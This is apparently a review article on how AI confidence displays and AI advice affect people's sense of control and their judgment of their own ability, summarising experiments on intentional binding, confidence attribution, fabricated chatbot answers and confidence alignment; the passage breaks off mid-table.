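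People clearly showed the usual binding effect, judging the gaps as shorter when they had pressed the key. But the strength of a person's binding was barely related to their ratings, with correlations of 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13 for the three delays, none of them significant. Noise in the binding scores is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people who showed strong binding at one delay also tended to show it at the others, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.72.

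Dewey and Knoblich conclude that their results do not support using this kind of binding measure in place of ratings. They caution, however, that the key presses so obviously caused the tones that participants may have answered from simple reasoning rather than from any feeling. The two measures might agree better when it is less clear who caused what, as is often the case when people work with an automated system.

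A defender of binding could add that a correlation across people is a demanding test. People use rating scales differently, so one person's 6 may be another's 8, and this can hide a real relationship. The French experiments depend instead on whether both measures move together when the same person goes from one condition to another. The measures did move together in Berberian and colleagues' flight simulator, though there were only four levels of automation to compare.

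Later evidence on whether people with stronger binding also give higher ratings of control is mixed. In the virtual-reality experiment in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, they did so in only one of six conditions, when they moved actively and the delay was shortest. *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences* reports a link between the two measures only in people who seldom experience depersonalisation, a sense of detachment from oneself.

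Binding may not occur in every person. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* reports two datasets in which the group averages showed the expected shifts in perceived time. In the first, 15 of 35 people had an average shift in the wrong direction for either the action or its outcome, as did 11 of 20 in the second. Binding may therefore be usable for comparing conditions across a group while revealing little about any one person.

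Researchers also dispute whether binding requires an intentional action. The original argument for using binding as a measure was that it does. *Beyond the "urge to move"* cites findings that binding is absent when someone else moves a person's finger, or when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes it twitch. But these movements usually come as a surprise, while people know when they are about to press a key, so the difference in binding could come from predictability.

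Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*, designed two experiments to remove this difference, each with 43 people in the analysis. In the first, participants either pressed a key themselves or had an experimenter press their finger down onto it, and then heard a tone. In a third condition, they heard two tones without a key press. In all three conditions, a cross disappeared from the screen shortly before the first event, so participants could tell it was coming. They then estimated the gap between the two events in milliseconds. The second experiment used the same design, but participants watched a light bulb in virtual reality.

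The average estimates, in milliseconds, were:

| | Own key press | Experimenter pressed the finger | No movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed by a tone | 287 | 303 | 336 |
| Followed by a light | 245 | 238 | 274 |

Gaps seemed shorter after a person's own key press than with no movement, as in earlier research. The difference between the first two columns measures the effect of intention. With the light, estimates were no shorter when people pressed the key themselves, and the data fitted no effect nearly seven times better than the effect the researchers were testing for. With the tone, the evidence was inconclusive.

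Kong and colleagues conclude that binding comes from prediction and from the way the brain combines sensory signals. They cite a 2019 experiment by Kirsch and colleagues that also made voluntary and involuntary movements equally predictable and found no difference between them. That experiment used a different method, in which people report where a fast-moving clock hand was when an event happened.

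Kong and colleagues' evidence is weaker for small effects. They based their choice of statistical test on an earlier study, in which the largest effect was 122.5 milliseconds. If they had expected effects smaller than about 57 milliseconds, the result with the light would also have been inconclusive. The display's apparent effects in the 2023 French experiment were all that small, ranging from 0 to 50 milliseconds.

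*On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* describes how binding could arise without any feeling of control. When two signals seem to belong together, the brain shifts its estimate of each towards the other. In the rubber-hand illusion, for example, people who see a fake hand stroked in time with their own hidden hand start to feel that their own hand is nearer to the fake one. In the same way, people might perceive a key press and the tone it causes as closer together in time than they are. The size of the shift would then depend on how precisely a person senses each event, not on whether they intended the action.

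Other researchers still hold that intention matters. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, tried to repeat a 2019 virtual-reality study by Suzuki and colleagues, which found equally strong binding whether people pressed a button or only watched a virtual hand press it. In three experiments with 26 people each, participants pressed a virtual buzzer, watched a recorded hand press it, or saw it go down by itself.

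In all three experiments, participants judged the gap to be shorter when they pressed the buzzer themselves than when they watched a recorded hand press it. The average estimates were 271 and 335 milliseconds in the first experiment, 315 and 351 in the second, and 378 and 410 in the third. The third experiment was the closest copy of the original, since each participant watched recordings of their own hand. Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that binding depends on intention and not just on causation.

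However, their experiments do not separate intending from moving, because people who pressed the buzzer also moved their arm and felt it move, while those who watched the recorded hand did neither. Kong and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having the experimenter move the participant's finger. The two sets of results are therefore compatible if the feeling of one's own body moving is what strengthens binding. Wiesing and Zimmermann also mention evidence that scores from the clock method and interval estimates are uncorrelated, so "temporal binding" may refer to more than one effect.

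Neither side's evidence settles how to read the French experiments. Participants always pressed the key voluntarily, and the press always caused the sound. Under both theories, binding should therefore occur in every trial, with or without the display. The 2023 results show a change in felt control only if binding also reflects finer differences between voluntary presses. Evidence that people's own presses produce more binding than those of a recorded hand does not establish this.

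Binding also measures a different kind of control from the one the display concerns. Kong distinguishes control over a decision, over a movement and over the movement's outcome, and finds that researchers have hardly measured the first. In the dot task, the system's confidence relates to the decision to go left or right, but the binding score concerns the link between the key press and a neutral sound unrelated to that decision. A person might feel that the system made the decision for them and still feel that they caused the sound.

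### Direct ratings have weaknesses too

Asking people how much control they felt would deal with that mismatch, because a question can be about the decision itself. But questions can invite the answers a researcher wants to hear, and *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* notes that a question may also change the experience. A person absorbed in a task may have only a vague background feeling of control until a question makes them reflect on it.

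Despite these problems, ratings of control are still worth collecting, with care. Vantrepotte and colleagues left them out in 2023 to protect the ratings of acceptability, but they could have collected the two kinds of rating in separate sessions or from separate groups. Without ratings of control, nobody can check whether participants with the worst system would have said they felt more in control, which is the most obvious check on a claim about feelings.

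The wording of the question also matters. "Did your key press cause the sound?" and "Did you decide which way to go?" can have different answers, and should on a forced trial. Kong predicts that suggestions from an AI will lower people's sense of having made a decision but leave their sense of causing its outcome unchanged. An experiment with confidence displays could test this by asking both questions after each choice.

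### Feeling in control and knowing when one is right

Optimists about confidence displays treat the feeling of control and knowledge of one's own ability as closely linked. Such a link would be natural if judgments of control are a form of metacognition, as psychologists have sometimes described them. In *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*, Constant, Salomon and Filevich tested whether people form judgments of control in the same way as metacognitive judgments.

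Participants moved a finger out of sight while a virtual hand on a screen copied the movement, either at once or after a short delay. In the confidence task, they made two movements, and the hand copied one of them with a delay. They said which movement they had felt more control over and how confident they were in that answer. In the control task, they made one movement and rated their control over the hand from 1 to 6. In some trials, the researchers dimmed the lighting to make the hand harder to see, which lowered accuracy in the confidence task by 10 percentage points.

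Poor lighting could affect a rating of control in two ways. People may simply report how much control they think they have, which will sometimes be wrong. Or they may take the poor lighting into account and give a more cautious rating, which requires some idea of how unreliable their impression is. Confidence judgments are usually thought to work in the second way.

Dim lighting made participants' ratings of control less extreme. Longer delays lowered the ratings in both conditions, but less steeply in dim light. Constant and colleagues compared mathematical models in which people do or don't estimate their own uncertainty. The model without this estimate best fitted the ratings of control, but not the confidence ratings. So the less extreme ratings of control in dim light may not mean that participants were allowing for their uncertainty.

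This analysis was exploratory, and controlling a virtual hand is very different from making a decision with an AI system's help. Still, it gives a reason to expect people's sense of control and their knowledge of their own ability to change independently. A confidence display gives people information about uncertainty. If people don't use such information when judging how much control they have, the display could help them judge their own answers better without making them feel more in control. It could also make them feel more in control for another reason, such as an easier choice, without teaching them anything about their ability.

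People can also be right or wrong about how much control they have. In *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2025) examined this with a game. Using a lever, 40 people swung a virtual ball around a pole to hit a target. Participants made two throws in a row, and in one the researchers altered either how the arm movement looked on the screen or the path of the ball. Participants then said which throw they had controlled more and how sure they were.

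On average, participants' confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well for the movement and for the ball. But people whose confidence did this well in one condition were no more likely than others to do so in the other. Charalampaki and colleagues tentatively suggest that people judge control over their body and control over its effects through different processes. This analysis was exploratory and included only 40 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

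The method may be more useful here than the result, because the researchers knew which throw they had altered and could score each judgment of control as correct or incorrect. In the French experiments, which had no such standard, a stronger sense of control counted as an improvement whether or not the person had more control.

### Control over a choice someone else has made

The forced trials show why that standard matters. Participants could not affect the choice of arrow, so an accurate sense of control over the decision would have been close to zero. But binding was at least as strong in forced trials as in free ones when confidence was hidden, and about as strong when it was shown. If binding measures felt control, people felt as much in control of imposed choices as of their own. If it does not, the 2023 experiment provides no evidence that a confidence display makes people feel in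 control.

Pagliari and colleagues, who acknowledge that deliberately creating illusions of control raises ethical questions, describe such illusions as commonplace in work with machines.

One of those questions is who takes the blame. The same researchers argue that people need a reliable sense of agency to assign causal, moral and legal responsibility. Suppose an operator confirms a manoeuvre that the system chose and that they had no real chance to refuse, and it goes wrong. If a display made the operator feel that the decision was theirs, they may accept responsibility for an error they could not have prevented. They would also have less reason to complain that the system never gave them a choice.

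## What do people conclude about themselves when the AI shows no confidence?

To learn how a confidence display affects people's knowledge of their own ability, researchers have to compare it with the same advice without the display. If an assistant answers "left" and shows no number, the user still has to decide how far to trust the answer, so they will guess how confident the assistant is. Adding "70%" should make them more cautious if they had assumed the assistant was almost certain, and less cautious if they had assumed it was close to guessing. The unguided free trials in the French experiments can't serve as the comparison, because participants saw no advice in them.

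An answer without a confidence number can also affect how people monitor their own thinking. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent AI answers weaken the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check themselves. For example, someone who reads a date in a well-formed sentence doesn't feel the struggle to remember it that might have led them to look it up.

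### How sure do people assume an AI is?

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments on how confident people think humans and artificial agents are, each with 52 to 113 people in the analysis. In the first, participants picked which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched what they took to be another person and a robot doing the same task, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident each seemed in each choice. The researchers generated both sets of choices by the same rules, so the person and the robot were equally accurate and equally fast. Participants still rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46.

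The gap remained when both agents responded with machine-like speed (64 for the robot and 52 for the person) and when the researchers replaced the robot with a "computer algorithm" that had no picture (57 and 48). It was smaller when the agents judged which of two countries had more people (63 and 59). When the agents judged the emotion on a face, the overall difference was not significant. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that people expect machines to be good at detecting patterns but not at reading emotions, and that they infer an agent's confidence from how skilled they expect it to be.

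Colombatto and Fleming tested this explanation with two algorithms. Participants first watched one that was right 54% of the time and another that was right 79% of the time, with feedback after every choice. In the second part, both were right 65% of the time and there was no feedback. Participants still rated the previously better algorithm as more confident, at 59 against 55. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that telling users how accurate a system is could prevent inflated impressions of its confidence. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it, since participants had to work out the accuracy by watching. The experiment also had no human for comparison.

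Participants also took fast choices as a sign of confidence, more so for the robot than for the person. A chatbot that answers hard and easy questions equally quickly could therefore seem equally sure of both.

"Inflated" here means higher than for a person who performs equally well. The ratings can't be compared with the machine's actual accuracy, because the scale ran from "not confident at all" to "very confident", and a rating of 54 is not a 54% chance of being right. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether an accurate percentage would disappoint or pleasantly surprise users.

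The assumed confidence probably affects what people do. In another of the experiments, participants made a choice, saw advice and could then switch. They switched more often when the advice came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. But they were not asked how confident the advisers seemed, so they may have switched more because they thought the algorithm was more accurate.

### Wrong answers and the willingness to say "I don't know"

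*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, on what happens when an AI gives a plain answer that is wrong. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so the model almost always made up an answer.

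In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved wrong answers. In the repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the table, "declined" and "right" are shares of all six questions.

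| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice on request, participants rated their confidence** | | | | |
| No payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Payment for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| **Advice on request, payment rule repeated at every question** | | | | |
| No payment for accuracy | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Payment for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
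| **Advice shown automatically, payment rule repeated** | | | | |
| No payment for accuracy | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Payment for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI answered more questions and got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. Payment made them more careful. When consulting the AI was optional, they consulted it on about 5.4 of the six questions without payment and 4.9 with it in one experiment, and on 5.3 and 4.5 in the next. They also got more answers right with payment. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without the AI, which cost them money. When the researchers repeated the payment rule at every question and offered advice on request, people with the AI would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, and people without it about 3 cents.

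The researchers measured self-confidence in only one experiment, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, people without the AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence was close to their accuracy on average. People with the AI had an average confidence of 75.9 but were right 10% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 66 points. With payment, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 5 points without the AI and 57 points with it. These comparisons treat the ratings as percentages, which participants may not have intended, but no plausible reading of the scale would close the large gaps among people with the AI.

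Asking about confidence may have changed how people behaved. People without the AI declined to answer less often in this experiment than in any of the others, and the researchers suspect that having to rate an answer encouraged people to guess.

Marcoccia and colleagues propose that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for responding, so that they answer when they would otherwise have admitted ignorance. Their figures also fit a simpler account, in which the threshold doesn't change and people are just much more confident. Under the payment rule, answering pays off whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. People with the AI and payment reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense given what they believed. To separate the two accounts, researchers could compare how often people decline to answer at the same level of confidence with and without the AI. The difference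 matters because a confidence display could correct a mistaken belief about how likely an answer is to be right, but might do little about a lowered threshold.

The researchers also argue that participants cannot have been relying on the AI sensibly, because its advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, and someone whose chatbot had usually been right about films had some reason to believe it again. The design isolates the effect of wrong advice and does not estimate how ordinary advice affects accuracy or confidence. Three stronger models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest question right. With advice like that, answering instead of saying "I don't know" could have raised people's scores. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether people would decline to answer as rarely when the AI is usually right.

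### When the help is real

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, studied people whom an AI did help. In their first study, 246 people solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test and had to send ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least one message about each problem. They got 12.98 right on average, compared with 9.45 for an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked on the same problems without AI.

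Participants thought they had done even better, estimating their score at 16.50 on average. People often overrate themselves without any help, so this overestimate does not show that the AI distorted their judgement. To address this, the second study, with 452 people, included a group without AI and paid people for judging their performance accurately. Fernandes and colleagues report that they found the same pattern as in the first study.

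The first study's questionnaire helps show where the overestimate came from. Participants answered these questions before and after the task:

| Average number right out of 20 | Guess before | Guess after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with the AI | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| AI alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |
| Participant without the AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (earlier sample) |

After the task, people overestimated the AI's score by about 4 points and their joint score by about 3.5. (A few people must have given impossible answers above 20 for the AI alone, but the average estimate was also about 18 in groups that showed no sign of such answers.) Overestimating ChatGPT may therefore explain much of the error in the joint estimate. If people largely accepted its answers and thought it got nearly 18 right, they would estimate 16 or 17 for themselves. That estimate might have been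 accurate with a model that did get 18 right.

Participants' estimates of how well they could do alone hardly changed after they worked on twenty problems with ChatGPT. They may have overestimated their unaided scores by about 2 points, but this comparison is rough because the actual scores come from other people.

Participants were also poor at telling which answers were right. Their confidence, rated after each problem, averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The probability that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance level. For 36 people it was no better than chance. People who knew more about AI did no better on this measure, and those who reported more technical knowledge overestimated their results slightly more.

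Fernandes and colleagues thought they might see the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overrate themselves and the strongest underrate themselves. The 110 lowest scorers averaged 10.8 and guessed 15.3, while the 22 highest scorers got 16 and guessed 17.7. The lowest scorers were further off, but this need not mean they had less insight, because when everyone guesses a similar number, those with the lowest scores will miss by the most. The researchers used a statistical model to allow for this and found the effect in the earlier sample without AI but not in their own.

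### Do people credit themselves or the AI?

A person's confidence in a chatbot's answer may come from trust in the chatbot or in themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked about the two separately in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. Participants wrote plans for four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before and after planning each event, they rated their confidence in planning it and in the AI's information, both from 1 to 7. The advice came from a GPT-4 model, and the researchers had removed a key step from each piece of advice to see whether participants would notice.

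In the first study, 200 people chose whether to see the advice. Those who asked for it tended to start with more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. Afterwards, they became more confident in the AI, while those who had declined became more confident in themselves. Because people chose whether to see the advice, these changes could reflect what kind of person asks for help. The second study removed this problem by randomly assigning 300 people to receive advice or not. Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

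Participants who sought or relied on the advice were more confident in themselves and wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. Their confidence may have come from the help they had just had, since the question was "How confident were you in planning this event?" Asking them to rate how well they would plan the next event alone would have been more informative.

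In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) proposes a general explanation for such results, called "metacognitive decoupling". In this account, AI improves people's output much more than their understanding. Because people judge themselves by their output, their confidence rises with it while their understanding lags behind. Koch expects this effect to be weaker in people who have other evidence of their ability, such as expertise or outside feedback. The paper draws on existing studies and adds no new data.

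The event-planning result fits Koch's account if the ratings reflect what people thought of their own skill. The result for the law school problems fits less well, because participants gave very different estimates for working with and without ChatGPT, and the estimate for working without it did not rise. People can evidently distinguish their own ability from the AI's when asked, but they may not think to do so in everyday use, when nobody asks.

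Evidence from schools suggests that this can leave people unaware of what they have failed to learn. Koch cites a field experiment with 994 students. Those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than a control group during practice, but 17% worse once they had to work without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), probably referring to the same experiment, reports that students who had practised with unrestricted access did not recognise the decline.

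### When AI advice lowers confidence

Advice from an AI can also make people less sure of themselves. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld ran with 440 people and published in the journal Decision Support Systems in August 2026. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much money to give the other person, predicted how much that person had given them and rated their confidence. They then saw what the researchers called an AI estimate. No AI was involved, and the researchers always set the estimate above or below the participant's own prediction.

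Participants were less confident after seeing the AI's estimate, and the fall was larger among those who rejected it. So people can keep their answer but become less sure of it. Soleimanof and Neufeld (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had reported that AI advice can lower confidence in judgements about other people. However, the 2026 experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall might have come from considering the same question a second time.

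These results may be compatible with the rise in confidence in the film experiments. People facing an obscure question about a film often had no answer until the AI gave them one. In the money experiment, they had already committed to a prediction when the supposed AI contradicted it. If this explains the different results, the effect of advice on self-confidence depends on whether it supplies a missing answer or contradicts an existing one. A direct test would ask people in the film task for an answer before they saw the AI's, then compare those who had one with those who didn't.

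A fall in confidence may be an improvement. Someone who is 90% sure and right 60% of the time is better calibrated after dropping to 70%. Salvador does not report whether the fall in the 2026 experiment brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but the results he describes give some idea of why calibration matters. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Among participants whose confidence did not match their accuracy, confidence made less difference to who took the advice.

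People may lose confidence before any disagreement occurs. In *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence*, Dolan (2025) reports an experiment by Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues (2024). Fourteen adults judged moving dots and rated their confidence before seeing a partner's answer. They were less confident when they believed the partner was a machine, although the researchers had told them that the machine and the human partner were equally good. Their accuracy was the same with both. Sanchez speculates that participants assumed the machine was better anyway, which would be consistent with Colombatto and Fleming's findings. The result needs repeating because the experiment had only 14 participants.

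The kind of help also seems to matter. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support. The confidence of those who worked unaided matched their accuracy best. People who left the judgement to the AI became overconfident, and those who left it both the remembering and the judging became underconfident.

### What a confidence display would have to correct

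In the film experiments, participants needed a warning that the model was making things up. A confidence display could have warned them, but only if the number was low for the invented answers. Showing 95% beside an invented uniform colour would have made matters worse. Hedged wording such as "I'm not sure" would also help only if it appeared with the invented answers.

On 20 law school problems, people thought ChatGPT got nearly 18 right, when it averaged under 14. Telling people it was "right on about 68% of these problems" might have corrected that overestimate. People also needed to distinguish their own right answers from their wrong ones, but the same statement on every problem could not help them do that. The displayed confidence would have to be higher on the problems the model got right, and people would have to use it when rating their own answers.

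Some people lose confidence in themselves when a machine disagrees with them. If their own answer is well founded, seeing that the machine is only 55% sure gives them a reason to keep it. If the machine is wrong but shows 95% confidence, they could doubt themselves even more, especially if people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence the AI displays.

The law school participants would not have learned from any of these numbers whether they could solve 9 or 12 of the problems alone, because the AI's confidence is about its own answer. To learn about themselves from it, people would need to answer first, compare their confidence with the AI's, and find out which answer was right.

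## Does seeing the AI's confidence help people judge their own ability?

The optimistic argument is that people who see the AI's confidence will compare it with their own and examine their own judgement. Suppose someone looks at a faint cloud of dots and decides, with 70% confidence, that it is moving left. The system then shows "right, 85%". The person looks again, wonders what their 70% was based on and realises that they were close to guessing. If the system turns out to be correct, they have a reason to be less confident about the next faint cloud. Over many such cases, their confidence should come to match their accuracy.

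People could also simply copy the AI's confidence. Someone who keeps seeing percentages in the eighties may start giving similar percentages without examining their own judgement. Their self-confidence should then move towards the AI's confidence, whatever their accuracy is, whereas examining their own judgement should move it towards their own accuracy.

### Does comparison make people reflect?

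In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) came close to making this comparison in an experiment on choosing meals for people with diabetes. They gave 108 people 20 questions each and tested six kinds of extra help, with 18 people per kind. Participants answered each question alone, then after seeing the AI's suggestion, and then with the extra help. One group saw the AI's confidence together with an estimate of their own performance. Another group had to enter their own confidence and guess the AI's.

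The group that saw the AI's confidence became significantly more accurate. They also got better at following the AI when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. The group that entered their own confidence did not improve significantly in either respect. Measured engagement rose in both groups. The researchers conclude that seeing the AI's confidence leads users to compare their judgement critically with the AI's, and that entering their own confidence encourages introspection.

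The reflection is an inference, though. Chen and colleagues compared engagement between the phases and used questionnaires about satisfaction and about the system's complexity, reliability, accuracy and trustworthiness. They did not report how participants' confidence compared with their accuracy, so the results don't show whether anyone became a better judge of their own ability. A person who sees a high number for the AI and a low one for themselves can accept the AI's answer without introspection, and will often be right to do so. Some people may not have reflected at all by the time the extra help appeared. One participant who had to enter their own confidence commented, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase."

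The difference between the two groups is also uncertain. With 18 people in each, the effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in the other even if the two kinds of help work about equally well.

### Self-confidence moves towards the AI's

Li and colleagues directly measured how self-confidence changed. They asked 270 adults in the United States to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and years of education. Participants moved a slider to show their answer and how sure they were, from 51% to 100%. They worked with an AI on the middle 40 of the 120 questions. The AI got 32 of those 40 right (80%) and showed an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was close to well calibrated. Without the AI, participants were right about 64% of the time.

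Participants worked with the AI in one of three ways. Some used it as an adviser and could revise their answer after seeing its prediction and confidence. Others worked with it as an equal partner, and the computer adopted whichever answer had higher confidence. The rest were supervisors who watched while the AI's answer became the final decision. Half the people in each arrangement also learned after every question whether they and the AI had been right.

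In all three arrangements, participants gave their own answer and confidence rating before seeing the AI's, so the AI's confidence on a question could not have influenced their rating on that same question. If showing the AI's confidence affected these ratings, the effect must have carried over from earlier questions.

The researchers measured how far each person's average self-confidence was from the AI's 80.4%, whether above or below. Someone who averaged 70% alone and 74% with the AI would have moved from 10.4 points away to 6.4. This distance should shrink if people's self-confidence drifts towards the AI's, an effect Li and colleagues call confidence alignment. The table shows how much it shrank compared with the first 40 questions, as values of d.

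| | While working with the AI | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| No feedback on answers | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Feedback after every answer | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

Participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence and stayed closer to it after the AI was removed, although part of the effect wore off. Feedback weakened this shift. Li and colleagues suggest that people who learn how often they are right adjust their self-confidence towards their own accuracy, which was well below 80% for most participants.

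The drift was probably small in percentage points. Among people who had the AI as an adviser, self-confidence differed from the AI's confidence by an average of 7.9 points in the middle stage, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. If the spread was similar throughout the experiment, an effect size of 0.42 amounts to about 2 points.

The three arrangements did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that people's self-confidence shifted only when they used the AI's advice. Li and colleagues think people imitate the confidence they observe, perhaps unintentionally.

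The experiment can't establish that the displayed numbers caused the drift, because everyone saw them. Most participants were less confident than the AI, so anything that made people more confident would also have brought them closer to 80%. Practice could have done this without improving their accuracy, which stayed the same throughout. The researchers reply that a general rise in confidence would not explain why some participants who began above the AI's level came down. But those participants might have come down without an AI, because people who give unusually high ratings in one set of questions tend to give less extreme ratings in the next.

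A stronger test would give everyone the same AI predictions but show some people an average confidence of 60% and others 90%. If the first group's self-confidence fell and the second group's rose, practice could not explain the difference.

### When does the drift help?

Whether people judge their own ability better when their confidence drifts toward the AI's depends on how the AI's displayed confidence compares with their accuracy. For example, a person who is right 60% of the time but reports 75% confidence on average is overconfident by 15 points. Suppose that an AI showing 90% would raise their average to 80%, that an AI showing 60% would lower it to 68%, and that each shift would change all their ratings by the same amount.

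| | Average on right answers | Average on wrong answers | Overall average | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before working with an AI | 79% | 69% | 75% | 15 points |
| After an AI that shows 90% | 84% | 74% | 80% | 20 points |
| After an AI that shows 60% | 72% | 62% | 68% | 8 points |

Calibration gets worse with the first AI and better with the second, but the person has not learned anything about which of their answers are right in either case. They are still 10 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and the order of their ratings has not changed.

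In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI while working with it, so moving towards the AI's 80% confidence took them further from their own accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so lowering their confidence would have helped them. The remaining 44 were underconfident, and a small rise would have helped them.

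The researchers support this with correlations between each person's calibration error and their distance from the AI's confidence, controlling for accuracy. Among the 25 people who were more confident than the AI, the correlation was 0.985. This result almost follows from arithmetic, because if two overconfident people are equally accurate, the more confident one must have the larger error on average. The correlations confirm whose calibration could improve or worsen, but not how much anyone's calibration changed. To show that, the researchers would have to compare calibration error before, during and after the work with the AI, and they report no such test.

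Li and colleagues suggest using the drift to correct overconfidence by giving overconfident people an AI that expresses less confidence. The designer would need to know roughly how accurate each person is, and could then simply tell them. If the AI expressed less confidence than its reliability warranted, the person would also be misled about how much to trust it.

People's confidence moved much closer to the AI's when they revised their answers after seeing its advice. In the adviser arrangement, their average confidence was 7.9 points from the AI's for the first answer and 3.0 points for the final answer. This is less worrying than the drift in first answers, because about 88% of final answers agreed with the AI, and a person who accepts an answer from a well-calibrated system has good reason to accept its confidence too.

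### People match each other's confidence too

Li and colleagues took the idea of confidence alignment from research on people who make decisions together. They describe an experiment by Bang and colleagues (2017) in which people made visual judgements and reported their confidence as a number. Partners' average confidence was more similar when they worked together than when they worked alone, even if one of them was more accurate. In an earlier experiment by Fusaroli, Bahrami and colleagues (2012), partners talked to each other, and most pairs settled on shared expressions for how sure they were. Pescetelli and Yeung (2022) found that people's confidence converged even when they could see each other's answers but didn't have to agree, and that the effect could last into later tasks they did alone.

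Matching makes sense for two people who need to combine their answers. Suppose they settle disagreements in favor of whoever is surer. If one says 90% and the other says 70% when they are equally likely to be right, the first person's answer will win every time. Using the scale in the same way solves this problem. *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) cites several studies, including Bahrami and colleagues (2010), for the finding that pairs decide more accurately when each member is well calibrated.

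The same habit of matching confidence can backfire with an AI. Two people can each adjust toward the other, but the AI's confidence does not respond to the person's, so only the person adjusts. Matching also hides differences in ability. Someone who is right 64% of the time but has learned to report 80% confidence looks as reliable as an AI that is right 80% of the time. If a computer then picks the more confident answer, as it did in the equal-partner arrangement, it will pick the person's answer too often.

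Li and colleagues found that participants with worse calibration in this arrangement made less accurate joint decisions (a correlation of −0.43). That figure probably overstates the harm from poor calibration, because people who are often wrong tend to have both a larger calibration error and less to contribute to a joint decision. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect participants' skill at the task.

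### The same advice with and without the display

In the first of three experiments with the same income task, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024, *Are You Really Sure?*) compared the same advice with and without the AI's confidence. Ninety-four people judged 20 cases each. For each case, they gave an answer, rated their confidence in it, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final decision. Fifty of them also saw the AI's confidence, which was well calibrated. It averaged 60% on ten cases, of which the AI got six right, and 90% on the other ten, of which it got nine right.

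Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to people's calibration error or accuracy. This is the most direct evidence on whether such a display improves self-judgement, and it shows neither that benefit nor the harm one might expect from confidence alignment.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. Ma and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect an effect size of 0.6, which is larger than any drift in the table above. Participants also had only 20 cases in which the AI's confidence could influence their own, and no step in each case showed them who was right, so they had little basis for correcting their self-confidence.

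### What helps people judge themselves

In their second experiment, Ma and colleagues removed the AI and compared three ways of improving self-confidence ratings. They randomly assigned 241 people to one of these methods or to a control group, and each person judged 20 cases in the main task.

One group had to consider the opposite before rating their confidence, by naming facts that might support the other answer and giving the most likely reason they could be wrong. A second group could bet up to 10 coins on each answer from an account of 200 coins, worth a dollar in total. A third group first worked through 20 extra cases, learning after each one the right answer and whether their confidence had been appropriate. At the end they saw their average confidence and accuracy, with a chart comparing the two at different levels of confidence. They then did the main task without feedback.

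| | Calibration error, compared with the control group | Accuracy, compared with the control group | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Lower | Higher | More mental effort, and participants found the process more complex |
| Betting | No significant difference | Higher | Needs a task on which people can reasonably bet |
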